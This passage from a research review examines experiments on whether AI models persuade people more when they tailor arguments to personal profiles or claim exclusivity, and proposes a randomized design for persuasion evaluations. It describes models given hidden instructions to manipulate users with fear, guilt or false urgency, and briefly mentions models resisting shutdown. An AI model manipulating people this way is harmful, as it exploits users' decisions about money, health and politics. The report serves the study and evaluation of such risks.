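The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring made the neutral assistant 7.6 points less persuasive (95% interval 1.0 to 14.2) after adjusting for participants' characteristics. It seemed to make the warm assistant 4.1 points more persuasive, but that could be chance (−2.5 to 10.7). Averaged over both tones, the effect of tailoring was −1.7 points (−6.4 to 2.9). The experiment is therefore better evidence that tailoring did not help than that it generally does harm.

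Tailoring did not raise trust either. The emotional trust scale measured whether people felt secure, comfortable and content relying on the assistant. The competent trust scale, despite its name, measured whether they thought the assistant was honest and unbiased and had integrity. Tailored versions scored slightly lower on both scales, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The two kinds of trust predicted persuasion in opposite directions. Each extra point of competent trust went with a further 3.5-point fall in people's confidence in the experts, while each extra point of emotional trust made the fall 2.9 points smaller. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who feel comfortable with an assistant but don't much believe in it may see it as friendly but incompetent. Tailoring reduced the neutral assistant's persuasive effect by roughly 7 points, but it barely changed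 either kind of trust, so in the researchers' model, changes in trust account for only about 0.3 of those points.

### Advice that used people's circumstances

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The market data were real, but the researchers hid the companies' names and chose stocks that people could reasonably rank in any order. Each participant then talked for up to ten minutes with an AI model that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, without regard to the participant's. Afterward, the participants ranked the stocks again.

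For half the participants, the AI also received a profile covering their age, gender, ethnicity, education, job, location, income, household and personal values. In every reply, it had to connect its argument to at least one fact about the person's life. The AI had the same evidence and the same instructions for ordering its arguments in both groups, and the researchers assigned its ranking in the same way.

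| Outcome | Untailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift in willingness to invest, towards the AI's first choice and away from its last | 27.4 points | 27.6 points |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Trust in the AI's morals (0–7) | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Quality of the AI's responses (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
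| How much people felt the AI had influenced them (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Tailoring produced a 24-percentage-point increase in the share of people who changed their ranking (95% interval roughly 12 to 36), while trust hardly differed. The data are consistent with an increase in performance trust of up to about half a point, but an increase that small would explain the result only if it had a very large effect on decisions.

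Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, and these ratings moved towards the AI's view by the same amount with or without tailoring (third row of the table). So it is unclear how much tailoring changed what people thought of the stocks. It may mostly have led them to reorder options they considered nearly equal.

The researchers also tested whether matching the AI's communication style to the participant's personality helped. Participants noticed the matching, but it had no clear effect on rankings once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

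### Why tailoring changed decisions in only one experiment

The two results conflict. Across the warm and neutral versions combined, 83 of the 150 people (55%) who first approved the flood budget and then talked to a tailored assistant switched to rejecting it, compared with 83 of the 141 (59%) who talked to an untailored one. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 15 points in favour of the untailored assistant to 8 points in favour of the tailored one, so it excludes a gain as large as the one in the stock experiment.

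The most likely explanation is that only the stock experiment used facts relevant to the decision. An analogy with gardening may help a gardener understand flood risk, but it doesn't give them a reason to want a smaller budget. Someone's age, income and attitude to risk are good reasons to prefer one investment to another. In the health communication framework's terms, Yazan and colleagues tested contextualization, while the stock experiment came closer to content matching.

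Irrelevant details may even make a message less persuasive. The tailored answers about the flood barrier were roughly 119 words long, compared with 98 for the untailored ones, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that the extra material diluted the argument. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because tailoring added as many words to the warm assistant's answers without making that assistant less persuasive.

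The AI's role also differed between the experiments. The stock AI had each person's ranking of the companies and the reasons for it, and it openly argued for a different order over several turns. The flood assistant had no information about the person's decision and was instructed not to recommend one. The stock AI had these advantages with or without the profile, so they can't explain the gain from tailoring by themselves, but they may have given it more opportunity to use the profile.

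There was less room for improvement in the flood experiment too, since most people who had approved the budget changed their minds even without tailoring. Some may have switched just because they were thinking about the question a second time. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without talking to an assistant. But only about 10% of those who first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests the assistant's arguments mattered.

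### Does more trust lead to more compliance?

Tailoring sometimes raises trust. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which personalized product recommendations made people trust a recommendation system more. They think this happened because the recommendations matched what people wanted, whereas their own assistant only explained the same arguments differently. But trust can explain a tailored message's success only if the added trust also changes what people do.

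Trust is an obvious explanation for the success of the Indiana phishing messages that seemed to come from friends, but people may also be more curious about a friend's message or feel that they ought to respond.

In experiments with chatbots, trust and compliance often diverge:

- In the stock experiment, less experienced investors trusted the AI's morals less than experienced ones did (4.75 compared with 5.46), yet they moved at least as far towards its ranking.
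- In the flood experiment, people who said they knew more about AI gave the assistant lower competent trust ratings but were more likely to follow it.
- In a charity experiment by Genç and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues discuss, a chatbot's personality affected how trustworthy people found it but not how much they donated.

The first two results compare different kinds of people, who may have followed the AI for reasons unrelated to trust. For example, a novice has less knowledge to use in challenging an argument about stocks. The charity experiment is more informative because the researchers controlled the chatbot's personality.

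### Why a survey cannot establish the explanation

The most direct support for the trust explanation comes from a survey of 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who had used chatbots for emotional support (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*). People who found the chatbot more personalized trusted it more, and those who trusted it more said they used it more often.

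With ratings of privacy, bias and how human the chatbot seemed held constant, people who were one standard deviation higher on personalization were 0.26 standard deviations higher on trust. One standard deviation more trust went with 0.35 standard deviations more use. In the model, the part of the relationship between personalization and use that runs through trust is the product of the two, about 0.09. The model also includes a route through perceived benefits, such as being available at any hour, which accounts for 0.15. Even if the survey is taken at face value, trust accounts for well under half of the relationship. Among people aged 45 and over, and among people without a college degree, trust had no significant relationship with use.

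The numbers also depend on the assumption that personalization and trust affect use, but use could also affect them. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night gives it more information to draw on, which can make its replies more personal. People may also come to trust whatever they use often. The model fits the data reasonably well, but a model with some of these effects reversed could fit just as well.

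A person's general opinion of chatbots could produce the same pattern, because satisfied users tend to rate everything highly. The main analysis also covered only people who already used chatbots in this way, so it left out anyone who distrusted them too much to start. Those people matter most for testing whether trust leads to use.

Finally, the survey measured perceived personalization but not how much chatbots actually tailored their replies, so it cannot show what tailoring does.

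### Why mediation analysis is weak evidence too

*Mediation analysis* tries to measure how much of one thing's effect on another passes through something in between. In an experiment on tailoring, researchers estimate how much tailoring raises trust and how strongly trust is related to compliance, then multiply the two.

Suppose the centre's tailored email raises trust by half a point and bookings by 4 percentage points. Suppose also that, among people who got the same email, those who trust the centre one point more are 6 percentage points more likely to book. By this analysis, the half-point rise in trust would account for 3 of the 4 percentage points, or three quarters of the extra bookings.

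That conclusion could be entirely wrong. People who already love pottery may both think well of the centre and be likely to book. If their enthusiasm explains the whole 6-point difference, trust has no effect on bookings, and the tailored email must have worked some other way.

Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It ensures that the people who got each email were similar to begin with, so the centre can be fairly confident that tailoring raised both trust and bookings. But the centre didn't randomly assign how much people trusted it. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* points out that in randomized experiments generally, a person's score on the variable in the middle is a response to the treatment, and other things can influence both that score and the outcome. To avoid this, the centre would have to change trust separately, perhaps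 by showing glowing reviews from past students to a random half of the people on its list.

Mediation analysis can also miss a real effect. A few survey questions can't measure trust exactly, and random error in the answers usually makes trust's relationship with behaviour look weaker than it is. According to *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding*, studies that use mediation analysis rarely discuss this error or the influences that random assignment doesn't control. *Causal mediation analysis* describes newer techniques that overcome some limits of the traditional calculation and make their assumptions explicit, although those assumptions may still be false.

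Another difficulty is that Yazan and colleagues measured trust in the flood experiment after people had made their final decision. Someone the assistant had just convinced would naturally call it honest and unbiased, so persuasion may have raised trust rather than the reverse. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish trust as the mechanism.

The stronger evidence against the trust explanation is therefore that groups given tailored messages did not trust the AI noticeably more in either experiment. Random assignment protects this comparison from confounding. However, both experiments measured trust only at the end, so tailoring could have raised trust early in the conversation and the effect could have faded by then.

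### When personal details lower trust

Tailoring can also reduce trust. If the centre's email mentioned that Ines walks past the building every Saturday at nine, she would be more likely to worry about being tracked than to appreciate the tailoring.

The best experimental test keeps the ad the same and varies what people learn about the data used to target it. *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising* cites research of this kind, in which ads became less effective when people learned that the targeting relied on information from outside the platform, or on things the advertiser had inferred about them without their input. Similarly, in the field experiment with ads for a mobile app, making the targeting explicit reduced the response. Neither result proves that a loss of trust was the cause, because people may ignore an ad out of irritation without thinking the company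 any less honest.

In a dissertation on political ads, Jansen found that recognizing microtargeting can make people see the sender as less credible. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, privacy was more strongly related to trust than any other factor measured (0.49, almost twice the figure for personalization). But people's answers about privacy and trust were so similar that the two scales may partly measure the same attitude.

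The flood and stock experiments were unlikely to provoke this reaction. Participants had just typed the information themselves, and Yazan and colleagues told the tailored groups beforehand that the assistant would use it. A company that buys or infers the same facts might get a worse response. Some people may also resent a message that seems aimed at their race or religion, no matter how the sender learned it, because they feel stereotyped.

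Wei and colleagues (November 2026) tested something more intrusive, the hidden use of heart rate and pupil size. Ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness fell abruptly after the announcement halfway through the session, by an estimated 1.57 points on a seven-point scale. They had not been declining beforehand, so tiredness is a less convincing explanation, although four conversations per person are too few to rule it out.

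Opinions did not show the same pattern as the ratings. Over the whole session, people moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations with adaptation (53%), compared with 12 of the 46 without it (26%), and there was no clear sign that the announcement weakened this effect. This suggests that people can come to think less of a persuader without becoming harder to persuade. Wei and colleagues did not report a measure of trust, however, so their study cannot show whether the announcement lowered it.

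### Does knowing about the tailoring protect people?

Knowing that a message is tailored doesn't seem to protect people much. Carrella and colleagues see the failure of their popup warnings as a problem for policies that rely on transparency, such as the European Union's AI Act.

In the stock experiment, people noticed the tailoring without being warned about it. When asked whether the AI's recommendations drew on information about them, participants in the tailored groups averaged 5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39 for the others.

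Other kinds of notice have had similarly weak effects. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even for people who believed the label. In another, warning users that an AI writing assistant was biased did not eliminate its effect on their attitudes.

One possible reason is that people overlook disclosures. Jansen found that disclosures with red text and an icon informed people better, and that recognizing the targeting could lead to more resistance. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button is easier to miss because users have to click on it, and *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* calls its information superficial. But overlooking the tailoring cannot explain the stock experiment, where people noticed it.

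A disclosure may also be too vague to act on. One participant in Wei and colleagues' study knew the chatbot was reading biological signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Someone who knows only that a message is tailored cannot tell which arguments the sender chose for them or what the sender left out.

Tailoring alone is not a reason to reject an argument. If Ines learns that the centre recommended the Saturday class because of her shifts, the class still fits her timetable. The stock experiment had no correct ranking, so it cannot show whether the people who changed their minds were worse off.

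People have more reason to resist if the sender's interests conflict with theirs. This may be why, in the transparency experiment, disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade worked so much better than disclosing that it was an AI. The warnings about the biased writing assistant suggest that even revealing a slant isn't always enough to make people resist.

Rahman and colleagues propose showing people an untailored version of the argument next to the tailored one, so they can see what the sender changed. They did not test this. Ines, for example, would see that the pottery course also runs on Tuesday evenings, which her email left out.

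## How should persuasion evaluations test personalization and exclusivity?

Persuasion evaluations should vary personalization and exclusivity separately and at random, then measure what people do as well as what they think. The best-known evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not varied either tactic.

### What companies and regulators test now

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) asked people to rate their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument written by a human or an AI model, and rate the claim again. The topics were newer issues on which few people have firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) later reused them. According to Noels and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most advanced model, was about as persuasive as the human writers. Everyone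 who received a given argument read the same text, so Anthropic's study could not measure the effect of tailoring.

Until April 2025, OpenAI included persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangers it must control before releasing a model. Its tests at the time included MakeMePay, a game in which one AI model tries to get money out of another. OpenAI said it would now deal with the risk in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

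Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Since the change, persuasion no longer triggers that rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even among the "research categories", the risks for which OpenAI is still developing tests. A RAND Europe researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem to be handled by society and regulators, or through its own usage rules.

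Google, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, still includes the category. It adds an earlier warning level for several other dangers, but not for manipulation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, is the most thorough of the company tests. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one option. For half of these participants, the instructions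 also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

One of the eight tactics was creating false urgency or scarcity. The researchers had another AI model look for the tactics in the policy conversations and checked which ones correlated with larger changes in belief. But they did not randomly vary each tactic, and the correlations can mislead because a model may apply more pressure to people who are already resisting it. The experiments also did not compare a model that had a profile of the person with one that had none. Akbulut and colleagues leave "highly personalised" techniques to future work.

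Their results also show why evaluations need to measure effects as well as count tactics. When instructed to manipulate people about public policy, the model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when given only a goal. Yet the instructions made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions on policy.

The European Union comes closest to requiring tests of personalization. Companies can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's part on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines harmful manipulation as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". The definition does not mention exclusivity.

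Every signatory to this part of the Code commits to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are signatories, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). OpenAI therefore still has a reason to test persuasion, even though its own framework no longer covers it.

Under the Code, evaluators should get at least as much out of a model as the relevant misusers could, though it does not prescribe an experiment. A political campaign or fraudster with personal data would put that data in the model's instructions, so a test that never gives the model such data arguably falls short of the standard.

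### Why existing studies cannot fill the gap

Academic studies do not fill the gaps in company tests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). Only one of the seven studies, the GPT-4 debates by Salvi and colleagues, used personalization, and only 300 of the 17,422 participants were in the personalized comparison.

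That number understates how much research exists on personalization. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025 and included only those that compared AI with humans. The second criterion excluded experiments such as Hackenburg and Margetts', which compared an AI model's tailored messages with its generic ones. Yet comparisons with humans are a poor way to isolate the effect of tailoring, as the debates showed. The seven studies also provide little evidence about compliance, since ten of their 12 results concern attitudes, one concerns intentions, and one concerns behaviour in a quiz.

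An experiment can even use tailoring throughout without measuring it. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, studied how training affects a model's persuasiveness. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues from one of five sources:

- A neutral text, the same for everyone
- A small open model trained on conspiracy websites
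- The same model after further training on persuasive arguments
- That model after a third stage, which trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments
- GPT-4

All four AI sources tailored their texts to the reader's demographics, politics and a personal value the reader had described. Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, while the third stage added almost nothing. These comparisons help show the effect of training because both sides used tailoring.

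The same design makes it impossible to tell what tailoring contributed. Tailored texts from GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than the neutral text did. GPT-4's arguments may have been weak and tailoring improved them a little, or they may have been good and tailoring made them less persuasive. An untailored version from GPT-4 would have helped to show which explanation was right.

*Tailored Truths* has a different problem because its most successful method combined personalization with invented statistics, a team of three AI agents and a live debate. That method had a 51% chance of moving people's opinions in the intended direction, compared with 32% for a text written by a human, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of personalization. Timm and colleagues also tested personalization and invented statistics separately, but with only 33 participants they could not measure either effect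 precisely.

### A design that separates the effects

Suppose the adult education centre wants to test whether an AI model can get people to join a free online pottery lesson. A week beforehand, everyone who has agreed to take part fills in the same questionnaire about their schedule and interests. The centre then randomly assigns each person one of seven emails.

The content can be generic, tailored to the recipient or mismatched. Each kind comes with or without a claim of exclusivity, which makes six emails. A seventh email has generic content but claims to be tailored ("we wrote this for you"). The table gives invented averages for how strongly people agree that the lesson would be worth their time, on a scale from 0 to 100.

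| Content | No exclusivity claim | "Only your group can join" |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 50 | 52 |
| Tailored | 51 | 55 |
| Mismatched | 49 | 51 |
| Generic, with "we wrote this for you" | 51 | Not tested |

Each effect is a difference between these averages.

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring, without the exclusivity claim | 51 − 50 | 1 |
| Tailoring, with the exclusivity claim | 55 − 52 | 3 |
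| Exclusivity, with generic content | 52 − 50 | 2 |
| Exclusivity, with tailored content | 55 − 51 | 4 |
| Fit between message and person | 51 − 49 | 2 |
| Claim of tailoring | 51 − 50 | 1 |

The *main effect* of tailoring is its average effect across emails with and without the exclusivity claim, which is 2 points. The main effect of exclusivity is its average effect across generic and tailored emails, which is 3 points. The *interaction* is the extra effect of exclusivity when the content is tailored, which is 4 − 2 = 2 points. Without the interaction, the email that used both tactics would have scored 53 instead of 55.

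The best way to make the mismatched emails is to swap the tailored ones. Ines, the nurse, would receive an email that the model wrote for a retired man, and he or someone like him would receive hers. The tailored and mismatched groups would then read the same set of emails, so differences in writing quality could not explain a difference in the results. The donation experiment with shared surnames used a similar swap.

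The generic email is still necessary because mismatched content can do worse than content with no personalization. In the example, tailored content scores 2 points higher than mismatched content but only 1 point higher than the generic email. The other point is the harm from sending people content that describes someone else's life.

The exclusivity claim must not suggest scarcity. The centre could divide participants into groups of 100 and hold a separate lesson for each group, with room for all 100 and nobody else. The email would then describe an offer that is open to few people but will not run out. It should not contain a deadline.

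Adding an eighth email, with tailored content and an explicit claim of tailoring, would show whether people respond differently to the claim when they can see that it is true.

The same design works for chatbots. The model can receive the person's own profile, someone else's or none, and the exclusivity claim can appear in its opening message. The mismatch created by using someone else's profile may not last long, though, because people will correct the chatbot. So researchers should also record how the model's first reply affects people, before it can learn much from them.

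### Keeping everything else the same

The emails should differ only in what the experiment is testing. They should all come from the same sender, concern the same lesson, contain the same facts about it and be about the same length. The best-known phishing trials did not meet this standard.

Evaluators should put as much effort into the generic email as into the tailored ones. If the model writes five drafts of each tailored email and keeps the best, it should do the same for the generic version. Otherwise, the experiment will partly measure the benefit of extra drafts. An exclusivity claim also makes an email longer, so emails without one need a neutral sentence of similar length, such as one explaining how to open the video link.

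In the DeepMind experiments, the choice of comparison probably affected how manipulative the model appeared. The model seemed least effective in the health experiments, where the control group's cards were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may be because the health cards presented the arguments as other people's reviews, while the investment cards presented them as analysts' views. The strength of the control can therefore determine whether a model looks dangerous or harmless.

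Researchers also need to check that the model tailored its messages. GPT-4 barely changed its arguments when Argyle and colleagues gave it a profile. A simple test is to show independent readers a tailored email and two profiles, and ask which profile it was written for. If they are right only about half the time, the model has hardly used the profile, and the experiment cannot measure the effect of real tailoring.

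The profile should include facts that bear on the decision, as in the stock-picking experiment. Ines's working hours would qualify, but her favourite football team would not.

### What to measure

The experiment needs at least five measures:

- **Perceived personalization:** how far people agree that the sender wrote the email for them
- **Perceived exclusivity:** how many other people they think can accept the offer
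- **Trust:** how honest and competent they think the sender is
- **Belief:** how worthwhile they think the lesson would be
- **Action:** whether they sign up, and whether they attend

Measures of perceived personalization and perceived exclusivity show whether each tactic changed people's impressions as intended. If an exclusivity claim does not increase sign-ups, for instance, people may not have believed it, or they may have believed it and not cared.

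Questions can change behaviour, so most participants should decide whether to sign up before answering any. Asking Ines whether the email seems personal might make her suspicious of it. But the decision may affect later ratings of trust, as it may have in the flood experiment. A small, randomly chosen group could therefore rate their trust first, and comparing their sign-ups with everybody else's would show whether the question affected the decision.

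The action should cost people a little time or money without exposing them to harm. In the DeepMind experiments, people could sign a petition, ask to speak to an adviser, or give up part of a bonus payment to support a cause, make an investment or try a supplement. These measures often gave different answers:

| Subject | Beliefs | Petition or request for advice | Use of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
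| Public policy | Changed more with AI | More common with AI | No significant difference |
| Investments | Changed more with AI | No significant difference | More common with AI |
| Health | Mixed results | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Measuring only beliefs would have missed these differences. It could also miss an effect of tailoring, as the ratings did in the stock-picking experiment.

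Results from one country may not hold in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the United States or the United Kingdom, 22 showed a significant difference in how people responded. The effect of exclusivity seems especially likely to vary, since people in different places may feel differently about being singled out. However, nationality did not predict this well in the studies of exclusive deals.

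### How many people does it take?

Detecting a 1-point effect takes thousands of participants if ratings on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers need the true effect to be about 2.8 times its *standard error*, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from one experiment to the next.

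If *N* people are divided equally among just the four emails with generic or tailored content, half get tailored content and half get generic content. The standard error of the difference between the halves is 2 × 20/√*N*, or 40/√*N*. For a 1-point effect, *N* must be about (2.8 × 40)², or 12,500 people.

By combining the two tactics in one experiment, evaluators can also measure the main effect of exclusivity with the same 12,500 people, because half of each group also saw the exclusivity claim. Two separate experiments would need about 25,000 people.

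The interaction is harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences, each based on half of the participants. Its standard error is twice as large, at 80/√*N*, which quadruples the number of people needed, to about 50,000.

| Size of effect | People needed for a main effect | People needed for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 500 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 12,500 |
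| 1 point | 12,500 | 50,000 |
| 0.5 points | 50,000 | 200,000 |

Testing all seven emails would take about 28,000 people if the goal is to detect 1-point effects but not interactions. The email with the claim of tailoring can be compared with only one other email, so those two need about 6,300 people each. The other five need about 3,100 each.

Asking people's opinions beforehand reduces the number of people needed. If earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the earlier ones lowers the standard deviation from 20 to 16, and the main effects would then take 8,000 people instead of 12,500. Showing everyone several messages would also help, but it suits tests of tailoring better than tests of exclusivity, because someone who receives six "exclusive" offers in a row will probably stop believing they are exclusive.

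Sign-ups need a separate sample-size calculation. Detecting an increase in the sign-up rate from 5% to 6% would take about 16,000 people, so a study large enough to detect effects on ratings may be slightly too small to detect effects on behaviour.

Existing studies are much smaller or divide their participants among many comparisons. Dalmiere and colleagues based their sample size on the 81% increase in odds from the GPT-4 debates, which they converted to an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. That figure does not measure tailoring alone. With about 160 people per group, their study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations. That would be 6 points on the scale used here, more than ten times the best estimate of what personal information adds to AI arguments.

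Google DeepMind could have tested tailoring without recruiting more people. About 6,700 of its 10,101 participants talked to the model. If the researchers had given the model a profile in a random half of those conversations, they could have detected a difference as small as about 1.4 points in the combined results, again assuming a standard deviation of 20. They could still have compared the two kinds of instructions.

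With this many possible comparisons, some will probably look significant by chance. Researchers should publish their main comparisons in advance, along with the smallest effect they would consider important.

### When a generic test is enough

There is a good case for testing most models with generic messages alone. Such tests are cheaper, need no personal data and are easier for other researchers to repeat. Having every model argue about the same issues under the same conditions also makes it easier to see whether new models are more persuasive than old ones. A generic test may miss very little if personal information adds only about half a point, as it did in the large UK study.

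That estimate comes from political conversations with models available in 2025. Newer models may use a profile better, and personal information may matter more in decisions about money or health than in arguments about policy. A company that has run only generic tests would not notice if the benefit of tailoring grew from half a point to five points.

The sensible compromise is to run the generic test on every important model and the larger experiment less often. A company might repeat the experiment when it releases a much more capable model or adds a feature that gives the model more personal information, such as memory of past conversations. The EU Code already distinguishes quick checks during development from a full assessment before release, so both tests could fit into the same schedule.

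The case for regularly testing exclusivity is weaker, because nobody has shown that it makes AI-written messages more effective. For now, one good experiment would be more useful than adding exclusivity to every evaluation. If that experiment found a large effect, companies could monitor how often their models make false claims of exclusivity without being asked.

### Can simulated users replace people?

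Researchers can also have an AI model play the recipient, as OpenAI did in MakeMePay. This costs far less than recruiting people and puts nobody at risk, but a model may not react as a person would.

In the DeepMind study, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones, under both sets of instructions. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants interact. A company that relied on simulations might therefore overestimate how manipulative its model is in practice.

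Timm and colleagues point out that, in earlier research, the texts AI models expected to be persuasive were often not the ones that changed people's minds.

Simulated users may be particularly unreliable for testing tailoring. If researchers tell a model to play a nurse who works weekday evenings, the prompt includes little else about the character, so an email about weekday evenings would address nearly everything the character cares about. A real nurse would also have other concerns, such as a budget, a sore back and a visit from her sister. Simulations could therefore easily exaggerate the value of tailoring, although researchers would need to test this.

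Exclusivity is also hard to test with simulated customers. A model playing a customer can generate a statement that it feels special, but it has no money at stake and no friends who were excluded from the offer. Its answers may reflect what people write about exclusive offers more than what people do when they receive them.

Before relying on simulated users, a company should run the same experiment with simulated and real people. The simulation has to predict the differences between the emails, since those are the effects the experiment measures, and it can get them wrong even when its average ratings are accurate. Suppose real people rate the generic and tailored emails at 50 and 51, while simulated people rate them at 48 and 53. Both groups average 50.5, but the simulation makes tailoring look five times as effective as it is.

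Simulations are still useful for preparation because they can reveal confusing instructions, or emails in which the model got a fact wrong. AI models can also help analyse real conversations if researchers check their work. The DeepMind team tested its AI judge on 499 replies, using 5,401 ratings by crowdworkers and additional ratings by experts and its own researchers. That judge only had to recognize tactics in a text, which is easier than predicting how somebody will respond to them.

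### How much deception is acceptable?

The experiment described here needs very little deception. The exclusivity claim can be true for everybody, because each lesson is open only to its group of 100 and the centre leaves this out of half the emails. The tailored emails can be accurate too. The one clearly false statement is "we wrote this for you" at the top of a generic email, and the centre would have to correct it afterwards.

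The mismatched emails are less straightforward, because they may contain wrong facts about the recipient. The centre can limit the harm by using only harmless details, such as schedules and hobbies. An email that wrongly implied someone had an illness or a debt could upset them, and one that revealed another participant's details would breach that participant's privacy.

Akbulut and colleagues used more deception. They invented the charities, investment funds and supplements, and participants could not leave the browser window to look up the charities. People who chose to donate or invest part of their bonus therefore believed their choice had real consequences. An internal review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had happened, then had to take a quiz on it.

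That seems a reasonable standard for research in which a model has instructions to manipulate people. Dalmiere and colleagues did not seek ethics board review, saying that their study only collected questionnaires and involved no intervention. Yet participants read texts designed to change their political opinions, some written by a model trained on conspiracy websites. They consented and received a full explanation afterwards, but independent reviewers might have asked whether the explanation corrected any false beliefs the texts had created.

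Researchers can check whether the explanation worked by asking for people's opinions again afterward. If people still hold a false belief, the explanation was not good enough. Researchers should also tell participants before the study that some messages will try to persuade them and may draw on their answers. This warning could make people more suspicious than they would be at home, but it applies equally to every version of the email, so comparing them is still fair.

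Some of the most worrying uses of exclusivity cannot be tested ethically. For example, researchers cannot tell lonely people that a chatbot has chosen them, ask them to keep it secret and see whether they hand over their savings. Experiments can test milder versions, such as whether presenting a free lesson as an exclusive offer makes people less likely to ask a friend about it. Evidence about real fraud will have to come from other sources, such as victims' reports and companies' records of misuse.
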